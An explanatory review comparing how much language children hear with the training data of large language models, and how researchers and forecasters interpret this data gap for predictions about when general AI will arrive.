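# What Children's Learning Data Imply for Forecasts of Sample-Efficient AI

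## How children and models are compared

Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is a measure of how little data a person, animal or computer program needs to reach a stated level of skill. Much of the current interest in it comes from comparing young children with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from examples. Children speak fluently after hearing some tens of millions of words, while companies now train the leading models on tens of trillions. AI forecasters infer a lot from this difference, but they disagree about what it means, partly because they are not always comparing the same things.

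### How a language model learns

Most of a language model's learning happens in pretraining, the first and largest stage. Developers collect text from web pages, books, code and other sources, and software splits it into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a punctuation mark. In English, one token is about three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

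The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. At each step it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "the cat sat on the", a half-trained model might give "mat" a probability of 5 percent. If the next token in the text is "mat", the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make "mat" more probable in that context. Nobody gives the model grammar rules or a dictionary. Grammar and facts both help in predicting text, and the model learns them by repeating this exercise trillions of times.

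Developers then fine-tune the resulting model, adjusting its parameters further with a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as answering questions. A user can also include a few worked examples in a request, and the model will often follow their pattern without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Bigger is not always better*).

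### Three kinds of efficiency

One learner is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same level of skill with less data. If one program scores 80 percent on a grammar test after 100 million words and another needs a billion words for the same score, the first is ten times as sample-efficient at that score on that test. The second program might still need fewer words than the first to reach 95 percent.

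This is an example of training efficiency, which counts all the data used to build the learner from scratch. Adaptation efficiency counts only the examples that an already trained model or person needs to master a new task. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the example of a teenager, who can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) uses a similar measure for software that acts on a user's behalf, the number of training examples needed for a given accuracy. It also warns that no method has a fixed efficiency and that the ranking of methods changes with the task. This warning applies beyond such software.

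Compute efficiency measures how little computation, rather than how little data, a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. An engineer who halves the calculations needed to train a model on the same trillion tokens, to the same final score, doubles its compute efficiency without changing its sample efficiency. Developers sometimes gain compute efficiency and lose sample efficiency by training a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model needs less computation per token.

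Compute efficiency is also the easier of the two to track, so it appears often in forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the computation required for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months). According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency turn computation into benchmark scores 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Neither figure measures how much text a model needs, so neither is evidence that machines are catching up with children.

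### The data gap and the choices behind it

The data gap is the ratio of the amount of language a model is trained on to the amount a child receives. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) puts this ratio at roughly 1,000 to 100,000. Any such ratio depends on four choices: whose data to compare, what to count as data, what level of skill both learners must reach, and when to start counting.

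The table shows how much the choice of person and model can change the number. The first three rows use Frank's round figures for people and for two models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla. The last row replaces the model with a current one, which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For simplicity, all four rows count each token as one word.

| Model and its training text | Person and language received | Ratio |
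|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 500 billion tokens | Well-read 20-year-old, 400 million words | about 1,250 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion tokens | Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech, 60 million words | about 17,000 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion tokens | Five-year-old who hears little speech, 6 million words | about 170,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 33 trillion tokens | Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech, 60 million words | about 550,000 |

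The ratio jumps in the last row because DeepSeek used 33 times as much text as Chinchilla's developers did. The data gap can therefore widen while models improve, and it does so whenever a company decides that more text is worth paying for. More vivid versions of the ratio rest on the same arithmetic. A human who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, according to *Brains over Bots*, a June 2025 announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. At a million words a month, Frank's upper rate for children, 92,000 years comes to 1.1 trillion words, or roughly Chinchilla's training text. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figure would be nearly three million years. Both figures measure the time needed to get through all the text the developers used, not how much of it a model needs to learn a language.

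The size of a model's training data depends partly on how the text is counted. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another recent model, gives its training text as 12.5 trillion tokens, but other developers' software splits the same text into more than 15 trillion because Motif's tokens can span several words. The comparison with children also depends on which kinds of text are included. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) breaks down the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 as about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent program code and 8 percent text in other languages. If only the general knowledge resembles what a child hears, the ratio of the model's data to the child's falls by about half.

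Corrections of that size hardly matter when the gap is a factor of thousands, but counting what children see and touch would matter. Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, or tens to hundreds of billions of tokens with the senses included, which would shrink the gap a hundredfold or more. Another adjustment favors the child, who has to pick out words from continuous speech, while a model receives text already divided into meaningful units. Wilcox and colleagues acknowledge the model's advantage but doubt that it is large enough to invalidate comparisons of how grammar and meaning are learned.

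The biggest mistake in casual comparisons of children and models is ignoring their different levels of skill. A five-year-old can hold a conversation but usually cannot read. DeepSeek tests its models on broad factual recall and university-level science, and few adults would do well on those tests. Dividing 33 trillion tokens by 60 million words therefore compares the text used to learn an encyclopedic range of facts with the speech used to learn ordinary conversation. An unknown share of those tokens went toward things the child has not learned.

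Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, measured how the amount of text a model needs depends on the skill being tested. They took versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by guessing hidden words, trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words, and compared them with the original, trained on about 30 billion. One test used minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, and counted how often the model gave the correct sentence the higher probability. At 100 million words, the models were within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and the remaining 29.9 billion words added only 6 points. On a test of commonsense knowledge, which asks what a pronoun refers to, scores rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. Performance on most of the language-understanding tasks was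 still improving at 30 billion. This kind of model therefore needs little more text than a child to learn grammar, but hundreds of times more to learn common sense.

Another approach is to limit what the text is about. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a large web collection down to material that an American pupil would meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age eleven, and trained a model only on that. When asked, the model described gravity as the force that pulls everything down, and Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics, as a cat with two faces. A model of the same design, trained on unfiltered text, gave textbook answers to both questions. LittleLearner is a much fairer match for a schoolchild than DeepSeek-V4 is, but it still used 88 billion tokens, some 670 times what an eleven-year-old would have heard at Frank's upper rate. The researchers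 chose the size of the training set and did not look for the smallest amount that would work.

"The level of an eleven-year-old" is an imprecise standard, even when the subject matter is limited to grade school. LittleLearner was better at dividing by multi-digit numbers than by single digits, although schools teach single-digit division first. The tests are also a problem, according to Frank, because researchers tend to give models complex reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of help. Some of the apparent difference between the two may therefore come from the testing.

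The comparison also depends on where the count starts. A teenager needs 20 hours to learn to drive if the count starts with the first lesson. If it starts at birth, the teenager has had sixteen years of moving about in the world, or roughly 80,000 waking hours, which is 4,000 times as much. (Even on that count, Patel estimates, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data.) Similarly, a model may pick up a new format from three examples in a request, but only after training on trillions of tokens. A consistent comparison would match a newborn with a model with random parameters, or an educated adult with a pretrained model. Comparing the driver's 20 hours with a model's entire pretraining gives a dramatic number that means very little, because it includes earlier learning only for the model.

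Patel argues that people also win the second comparison. An educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas AI companies pay hundreds of specialists to write examples for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. In-context learning seems to be a counterexample, since a handful of examples is often enough, but it is hard to tell whether those examples teach the model something new or only call up what pretraining already covered. LittleLearner allows a cleaner test because its builders know what it has never seen. When Li and colleagues gave it examples from beyond fifth grade, it made better use of what it had already learned but did not gain the new skills. Further training with a larger share of advanced material did little more. The model was fairly small and tested largely on school mathematics, so bigger systems may behave differently,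 but the result is a reason to be cautious about calling in-context learning fast learning.

### Scaling laws and the child as an existence proof

Forecasters usually compare the child's record with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record how well each predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve that they can extend to larger models. The curve typically flattens because each doubling of the data removes about the same fraction of the error that more data could still remove, so each further gain requires more text than the one before. Wilcox and colleagues describe an influential version in which a developer with a growing budget should double the training data whenever the model doubles in size. That advice largely explains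 why training sets grew to trillions of tokens. The fits come mostly from models trained on billions of tokens or more, and Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) point out in *Baby Scale* that much less is known about the curve at the scale of a child's experience.

A scaling law describes a particular way of learning. Increasing the data or the model's size moves a model along the curve, while a better method would have a lower curve. Patel concludes from the data gap that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether."

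Arguments about AI cite children's learning as an existence proof, a term from mathematics for an argument that something exists which need not show how to find it. If a brain can reach fluent speech and flexible reasoning on tens of millions of words, then at least one physical system can learn from that little language, and current models' need for far more comes from current methods. Aidan Smith, a co-founder of the startup Flapping Airplanes, called the brain an "existence proof" in a TechCrunch interview, which AIChief's *Flapping Airplanes AI's future demands radically different approaches* relays. The company has raised $180 million to look for a method that needs less data. It estimates that people need between a hundred thousand and a million times less data than today's models, as The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports. The low end of that range is the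 high end of Frank's.

Children show that sample-efficient learning is possible, but not when AI will achieve it. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an airplane. It is also unclear exactly what children show to be possible. Frank lists three possible sources of their advantage: what evolution built into the brain, the richness of the senses, and the social, interactive way in which children learn language. If the advantage comes mainly from a better learning procedure, engineers might copy it and train a capable model on a small library. If it comes mainly from the senses or from conversation, they would have to supply those as well, so the model would need less text but a lot of other data.

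## What forecasters conclude from the data gap

Everyone in this debate agrees that language models train on far more words than children hear. They disagree about the cause, and about how much the gap matters for when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do roughly whatever a person can, will arrive. Some forecasters conclude that the brain uses a much better learning method, which AI researchers have yet to find. Others think most of the difference would disappear in a fair comparison. Researchers who study children tend to attribute the gap to the kind of experience children have. Some people who build models think the gap matters little, because AI can advance by other means.

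### A better method exists and is missing

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued at length that the data gap reflects a missing method, some months before he shortened his timelines. He wrote that models have improved mainly because companies train them on more and better data, with little sign that they learn more from each example. Much of the new data comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Patel sees this as turning computation into data. It works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so companies first need worked examples from human experts. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while a model may attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times.

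Patel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but cannot as easily copy a company's secret techniques. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if secret techniques were driving progress. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since rivals also hire each other's staff and can discover the same techniques independently.

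An obvious objection is that the brain may simply be bigger. Larger models need less data to reach a given score, and the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, against Patel's figure of roughly 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. Patel answers with the scaling law from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, where L is the model's error, N its number of parameters and D its number of training tokens:

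L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its training set. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to its limited data. Because the terms add, enlarging the model shrinks only the size term. In a model that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the ratio of the size term to the data term equals the ratio of the fitted exponents, β/α = 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same total error, and it would need about 8.5 times less text (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten and compares it with a data gap of thousands to millions of times.

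The calculation is sound for a fixed error in predicting text, but people are poor at predicting text, and language models were already better at it in 2022. The formula therefore doesn't directly estimate how much text an enormous model would need to hold a conversation or reason like an adult.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more concerned with generalization, which means applying what one has learned to something new. In the November 2025 interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career,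 and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first.

Sutskever grants that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Because people learn those well too, he infers that they have a better general way of learning than current AI models. He also allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers assume, which would make the brain's method harder to reproduce. He has ideas about the missing principle but declined to describe them, so outsiders cannot judge them.

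The machine-learning researcher Albert Gu draws the broader conclusion, in *More learning, less data*, that human learning shows there is a more efficient algorithm, training objective or network design, or some combination of the three. The human example can't establish much more than this without further evidence about the brain.

### The same premise, opposite forecasts

Even if current AI lacks a necessary method, forecasters can still disagree about when someone will find it and what will happen afterward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and the writer Yarrow Bouchard both think that current AI lacks something fundamental, but they expect very different futures.

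Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that language models will never become AGI and that a different, brain-like kind of AI eventually will. His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he takes to be a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random. Its design has to be compact enough to fit in the genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to it. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" for researchers to find. He guesses that training such a system from scratch would take something like a single gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, rather than a data center. If so, tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough hardware to build one, and governments could not control the technology by watching large data centers. Once a brain-like system does anything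 impressive, he expects it to surpass people in nearly everything after perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work, and within about two years at most.

This hardware estimate rests only partly on the data gap. An earlier post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from how much computation the brain performs. It also estimates that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, despite having 100 trillion synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Explaining away the whole data gap would therefore weaken Byrnes's forecast without refuting it.

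Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists data efficiency as one of six problems that researchers must solve before AGI is possible. The others are planning in nested steps, learning continually, learning from video, generalizing, and being reliable. Bouchard argues that progress in basic science is hard to predict and that researchers are unlikely to solve all six very soon, so AGI is "very unlikely within, say, the next five to ten years." Beyond that, Bouchard declines to choose between 30 years and 120.

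Bouchard's examples of poor data efficiency come from older kinds of AI. One is an image classifier that needs 1,000 photographs of bananas to recognize them with 91 percent accuracy. Another is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games, equal to 18.5 years of continuous play, before it began practicing against itself. These systems learned without the broad pretraining that a language model gets, so although they illustrate low training efficiency well, they are weak evidence about how quickly a pretrained model can learn a new task.

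Byrnes has called the two views "very compatible," and their dates overlap, since his usual answer is "probably 5 to 25 years." They differ more over what a breakthrough would achieve. Bouchard thinks five other problems would remain after data efficiency was solved. Byrnes expects one discovery to solve most of them together, because a single brain design already does so. Believing that a method is missing is therefore compatible with AGI in 2032 or in the next century, and a forecaster needs some other reason to choose between those dates.

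### The comparison is unfair

Samuel Knoche rejects the premise that Byrnes and Bouchard share. In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, he divides the gap into several parts and argues that familiar causes explain most of it.

One cause of the data gap is priors, the assumptions a learner has before it sees the data. Knoche cites a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple video game to hide the cues people normally use. They replaced recognizable objects with plain blocks and disguised which surfaces and ladders a player could use. When they hid the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and many players resorted to memorizing moves. Most of these changes barely affected a learning program tested on a smaller related game, because it had no prior knowledge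 of what objects such as ladders were for. The experiment suggests that much of people's speed comes from prior knowledge. A tenfold slowdown is much smaller than a data gap in the thousands, but the experimenters could not remove the players' basic ideas about space and cause and effect.

Knoche also counts sensory input, and estimates in an appendix to the post that a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as there is in the text used to train a leading model. Patel and Byrnes both object that people born blind are no less intelligent.

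Another cause of the gap is that text has been plentiful, so developers have had little reason to use less of it. Knoche notes that a model trained on the same text up to four times learns almost as much as one trained on an equal total amount of new text, but new text has usually been the more economical choice. The data gap therefore overstates how much text current methods need.

Size also contributes to the gap. Knoche puts the brain at 150 trillion synapses, 15 times the 10 trillion parameters that one of the largest models is rumored to have. Patel calculates that even a model of unlimited size would reduce the text needed by less than a factor of ten. Size therefore can't be the sole explanation, but Knoche's argument doesn't require a single cause, because the causes multiply and three independent factors of ten would account for a gap of a thousand.

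Knoche thinks closing the rest of the gap is mostly a matter of applying known techniques to language models on a large scale, which developers have not yet done. The most important technique is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to predict the results of its actions and then practices using those predictions. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that works this way, gets about two hours of real play in each of 26 Atari games. It beats the human benchmark in 15 of them but fails badly in some that require long exploration. In Private Eye, it scores 100, against about 70,000 for a person.

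Byrnes doubts that such programs show machines catching up. They save real experience by practicing a great deal in imagination. A person who replays a chess game mentally notices little else, so for people imagined practice mostly replaces real experience instead of adding to it. If a program needs 40 million games to master chess, that number still matters even if it plays most of them internally. Byrnes's point matters most to a forecaster who wants to know how closely a machine's learning resembles a brain's, but a developer with little data and plenty of computers can ignore it.

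Knoche concludes that nobody should expect to train an AGI on a gaming chip, because the techniques that save data mostly require extra computation. He estimates that the necessary computation is probably more than a thousand times what the best gaming chip can do. Knoche also concludes that the data gap is no reason to think AGI is far away, because researchers already know roughly what the missing pieces are. The argument is plausible for each cause of the gap separately, but it is less secure as a whole, because nobody has yet combined the pieces in one system and shown that the gap closes.

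### The learner driver

Patel, Sutskever, Byrnes and Knoche all use the example of learning to drive. Estimates of the practice a teenager needs range from 10 to 30 hours. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles using its driving software under human supervision. Knoche objects that the teenager's figure leaves out nearly two decades of earlier learning.

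In the discussion that followed the post, Byrnes agreed and proposed an equal comparison, in which engineers would give a general-purpose learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, along with videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes argues that no existing program would then drive like a person. If one could, he says, somebody would already have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. This argument is stronger than the usual one because the person and the program both start with years of general experience.

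Knoche conceded that some ideas are still missing, especially about how a program can learn a model of the world that carries over to new situations. Knoche still thought there was about a 60 percent chance that a vastly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. If that means driving around the clock, it is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours of practice but only about a fifth of the teenager's waking hours so far.

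A model the size of a human brain would also not fit in a car, because it would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. That computer has 16 gigabytes, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The driver's brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. A synapse and a parameter may not be equivalent, but on any similar count the car's model is tiny compared with the brain, and Knoche argues that Tesla and Waymo have to compensate with enormous amounts of data.

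The Chinchilla formula gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Patel's factor of ten applies to a model whose size and data are in balance. If a model is so small that its size term is five times its data term, removing the size term would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 600. That would explain much of the difference between the car and the teenager if driving follows a law like the one for text, which Knoche only supposes.

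Byrnes does not accept that the car's computer is the obstacle, because engineers can train a model of any size in a data center and test it in a simulator. A large program that learned to drive in 30 hours would be worth building even if no car could run it. In a similar example from Patel's essay, a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still cannot do complex, open-ended work with one after millions of hours of demonstrations. Onboard hardware matters less in this case, since a robot arm on a factory floor can be connected to a computer of any size. Small models probably explain some of the inefficiency of self-driving cars, but they do not explain why robots in general learn slowly.

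Sutskever has another explanation for how quickly the teenager learns to drive. New drivers can feel that they are driving badly before an instructor tells them or they have an accident. Researchers call a program's equivalent of this feeling a value function, an estimate of how well things are going before the outcome is known. Reinforcement learning for language models often doesn't use one, so the model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until it receives a score at the end. Sutskever expects value functions to speed up training. But he thinks a program could learn the same things more slowly without them, so he doesn't consider them the deeper reason why people generalize better.

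### Children get a better kind of experience

Psychologists who study language learning put less weight on the learner's internal mechanisms and more on what the child does. Caroline Rowland and colleagues proposed in 2025 that children learn language quickly because of how they learn from information, not how much they receive. As the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics explains their framework, a child constantly creates chances to learn by crawling toward a toy, putting it in the mouth or pointing at it. The child sees, hears and touches things at the same time, so the word "ball" comes with a round thing that rolls. The child's abilities also change, and an infant who learns to walk can reach new things and bring them to other people. A language model, by contrast, receives a fixed collection of text that people wrote for each other.

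A learner that chooses its own examples can, in principle, need far fewer of them. Suppose someone has to find a secret number between one and a million and can learn whether any given number is above or below it. Someone who chooses the numbers can halve the range each time and finish in about 20 questions, while someone who receives numbers at random may need hundreds of thousands to find the exact answer. If children's pointing and questioning work anything like this, a fixed collection of text, however large, is a poor substitute for their experience.

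*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, acknowledges that children's ability to choose what they explore could in theory account for the entire data gap. But it points out that what children actually choose does not look like especially good data. For example, when a toddler drops a spoon for the tenth time, the result does not obviously rule out half of the remaining possibilities.

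Rowland suggests that AI researchers may need to rethink their designs "from the ground up." If children's advantage comes from acting and getting a response, this will take more than a better method for learning from text. Developers will also need robots, realistic simulations or people willing to talk to the model, and progress will depend on how quickly and cheaply companies can provide them.

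### The gap matters little

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, responded to Patel's essay by questioning whether sample efficiency should guide the field. He compared the preoccupation with it to the career mistake of working on one's weaknesses instead of building on one's strengths. Lambert accepts that the brain shows sample-efficient learning is possible. But he sees no guarantee that brain-like AI will be the most interesting kind, and he suggests that reaching it might take $100 trillion of research on chips and methods. He expects the next models, built with technology that companies already have, to be "extremely transformative." On this view, a forecaster who waits for a breakthrough in sample efficiency is trying to predict when an unpredictable discovery will happen, while ignoring changes that are almost certain to come.

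Patel replied that the current approach is clearly working and that companies are right to pursue it, but he still thinks the comparison with people shows what researchers must solve before AGI. He added that if models are already this useful without learning efficiently, models that learned like people would be much more powerful, because they would keep the advantages of software, such as speed and the ability to train on far more data.

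Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* applies similar reasoning to the automation of AI research. Forethought expects that when AI first matches human researchers, it will be worse at generalizing and at learning from few examples, but will make up for this by thinking faster and running many copies at once. A shortage of good human data might make each step of progress take 50 percent longer. If each step would otherwise have been shorter than the last, that would still be true after the slowdown, so progress would start more slowly but still accelerate.

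According to Patel, the leading companies intend to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If this works, the missing method could arrive soon even if it is very hard for people to find. The record so far partly supports Lambert, because models have improved greatly while the data gap has widened. A company can also spread the cost of wasteful training over very many users. But these advantages help most with common tasks, for which examples are plentiful or a program can check the answer. They help less when data are scarce and every attempt is slow or expensive, as in much of robotics. Lambert's argument therefore supports the forecast that AI will have large effects soon better than the forecast that it will soon do everything people can.

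### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can investigate:

- How large is the gap between learners with the same skill? If a model trained on as many words as a child hears acquires most of the child's grammar, the trillions of tokens in current training sets mainly reflect the other things that models learn.
- Do the senses and evolution make up for the text that children never receive? Knoche's argument depends partly on a yes. Patel, Sutskever and Byrnes think that neither comes close to explaining human learning.
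- What can existing methods learn from a real child's experience? A program trained on what one infant saw and heard is the nearest available version of Byrnes's equal comparison. If it learned what the infant learned, the case for a missing method would be much weaker.
- Does it matter whether the learner can act, ask questions and get answers? If a passive program learns just as much from the same material, Rowland's explanation loses most of its force as an account of the gap.
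- How fast are developers reducing the data they need, and does each saving cost more computation? Byrnes expects a discovery that saves both at once, while Knoche expects developers to pay for most further savings in data with extra computation.
- Which kinds of work, AI research above all, can AI take over without learning as efficiently as people do? If it can take over most of them, timelines depend much less on the answers to the other questions.

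## How many words children hear

The data gap depends on how many words a child hears, and nobody has counted them all for even one childhood. Researchers record or watch families for a few hours or days and extrapolate to months and years. Montag, Jones and Smith (2018), in *Quantity and Diversity*, put the average at 20,000 to 38,000 words a day, with some children hearing as few as 2,000 and others as many as 50,000. Over five years, that range would run from under 4 million words to more than 90 million. Some of the variation reflects real differences between families, and some comes from how researchers measure speech and which speech they count.

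### From an hour of recording to five years

The oldest method is to record a family at home for one or a few hours and transcribe every word. The transcript accurately records what people said and usually shows who was talking to whom. But transcribing is slow, so the samples are short, and parents who know a researcher will listen may talk more than usual.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, uses such samples to estimate yearly totals. In transcripts of 42 children from two earlier studies, adults spoke an average of 1,537 words an hour to the child. Assuming 12 waking hours a day, that makes about 561,000 words a month, or 34 million by the fifth birthday. A child one standard deviation above this average hears 1.71 times as many words, so about two-thirds of children would have heard between 20 million and 58 million words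 by age five.

Every step of the multiplication relies on an assumption. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* uses 3,600 words an hour, the average in a collection of transcripts called the Manchester corpus, and assumes only 8 hours of exposure a day. This gives 42 million words between the ages of one and five. Frank's 12 hours a day would give 63 million at the same rate. Extrapolating from a lively recorded hour also gives too high a total if nobody is talking for much of the rest of the child's day. The assumption that adults' rate of talking stays constant as the child gets older is better supported. Frank checked it against four other sets of recordings and found no significant change between 8 and 36 months, although the totals for older children extend the rate beyond those ages.

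Day-long recorders avoid some of this guesswork. The most widely used system, LENA, combines a small device that the child wears with software that estimates who is speaking and how many words adults say. *Growing Up in a Digital World* gives LENA counts for 84 two-year-olds, who heard an average of 17,267 adult words a day, with a range of 4,228 to 34,418. Over five years, the average would come to about 32 million words, the lowest count to 8 million and the highest to 63 million. The average is close to Frank's newer figure of 34 million, and the extremes to the bounds of 6 million and 60 million that he proposed in 2023. The agreement is partly luck, because LENA counts any adult speech near the child, while Frank's hourly rate covers only speech to the child. A count from one or a few days also catches unusually quiet and unusually talkative days, so the true five-year extremes are probably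 closer together.

*Fifteen Years of Child-Centered Long-Form Recordings* (Peurey, Lavechin and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of 33 studies that compared the LENA software's speaker labels with human judgments. On average, LENA found 64 percent of the speech that people attributed to a given type of speaker, and 59 percent of its labels were correct. Missed speech and false labels partly cancel in a total. At these average rates, LENA would find 64 of 100 minutes of adult speech and add about 44 minutes of other sound, so its total of 108 minutes would be only 8 percent too high. But the errors may not always cancel. In some studies, LENA found as little as 11 percent of the target speech. If it also added few false labels, it would undercount by a factor of about nine.

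Other errors come from the household or the recorder rather than the software. Families switch the recorder off or leave it on a table or in a drawer, and a television can be mistaken for a person in the room. Peurey and colleagues describe a test of two cheap recorders that looked identical. On a score that combines both kinds of labeling error, one reached 45 percent and the other 68 percent, and the worse one cost more. They expected labels to be less accurate in noisy rural settings with many children, but found no significant difference from cities.

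A compromise is to take short clips from a day-long recording and have people mark who is speaking and to whom. The clips come from the whole day, so they are more representative than a single visit, and human listeners can tell whether an adult is addressing the child. But the clips cover only a small part of each day, so one long conversation or one nap can considerably shift the estimate for a child.

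### The 30-million-word difference

The best-known estimate of how much families differ comes from the American psychologists Betty Hart and Todd Risley. In 1995 they reported that children of professional parents heard three times as many words as children in families on welfare (recounted in Cristia, Dupoux and colleagues, 2019, *Child-Directed Speech Is Infrequent in a Forager-Farmer Population*). They projected that the difference would reach 30 million words by the time the children started school. With the threefold ratio, that implies totals of about 45 million and 15 million words. Montag and colleagues connect the projection with a considerable public health effort to get parents to talk more to young children.

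Larger studies have found much weaker links between families' social position and the amount of speech. *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* (Bergelson, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2023) pooled more than 2,500 day-long LENA recordings from 12 countries, about 40,000 hours in total. The children were between two months and four years old, and their mothers' education ranged from no schooling to advanced degrees. The mother's education did not predict how much adults talked around the child or how much the child vocalized. The result held in the North American recordings alone, and also when different software was used on the recordings whose original audio was available.

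The study counted vocalizations, which are stretches of speech of any length, rather than words. If educated parents use longer sentences, they could say more words in the same number of vocalizations. The software also could not reliably separate speech to the child from speech the child overheard, and this distinction seems to explain part of the dispute. Bergelson and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies, mostly based on short laboratory recordings, in which social position correlated at 0.34 with speech addressed to infants but at only 0.09 with all the speech around them. The first would account for about 12 percent of the variation between families, and the second for less than 1 percent. Better-off parents may therefore talk to their children more without the children hearing more speech overall.

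In the 1,001-child study, children who heard more speech also produced more, with about 27 more vocalizations an hour for every 100 additional adult vocalizations. This could mean that hearing speech helps children talk, but talkative children may also draw more speech from adults, and talkative parents may pass on genes for talkativeness. The amount of speech children hear may well matter for their school performance, but even the full difference Hart and Risley reported would change the data gap by only a factor of three.

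### Children whom adults rarely address

Differences between cultures are larger. Cristia and colleagues studied the Tsimane, who farm, fish and hunt in lowland Bolivia. Between 2002 and 2005, anthropologists visited groups of households in six villages for two or three hours at a time. Every half hour they noted up to two things that each person was doing, rather than using recorders. The observers were interested in how people spent their time, not particularly in language, so families had little reason to talk more than usual.

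The observers made 1,546 notes of this kind on Tsimane babies under one year old, and somebody was talking one-on-one to the baby in only 18 of them, which is equivalent to 0.7 minutes an hour. The rate stayed below one minute an hour until the age of four, while other people present received about four minutes each. The children's rate rose to about two minutes an hour between the ages of four and eight, and to about four between eight and eleven.

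The study measured speech in minutes, so its results have to be converted to words. At 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking rate, less than one minute an hour for 12 hours a day comes to under 2.6 million words by the fourth birthday, about half of Frank's lower bound for that age. The true number could be higher. Observers could record only two activities per person, so they may have missed speech when a mother talked to her baby while cooking and minding another child. Cristia and colleagues estimate that, at worst, this would make their figures four times too low. The figures also exclude speech to groups and everything said after dark.

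Later recordings suggest that the definition of input matters as much as the method. For *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2023) had 24 Tsimane children wear recorders for a day. Counting background and overlapping voices, as well as sounds that were not words, gave an estimate of total input four times as high as counting only speech that was near and clear.

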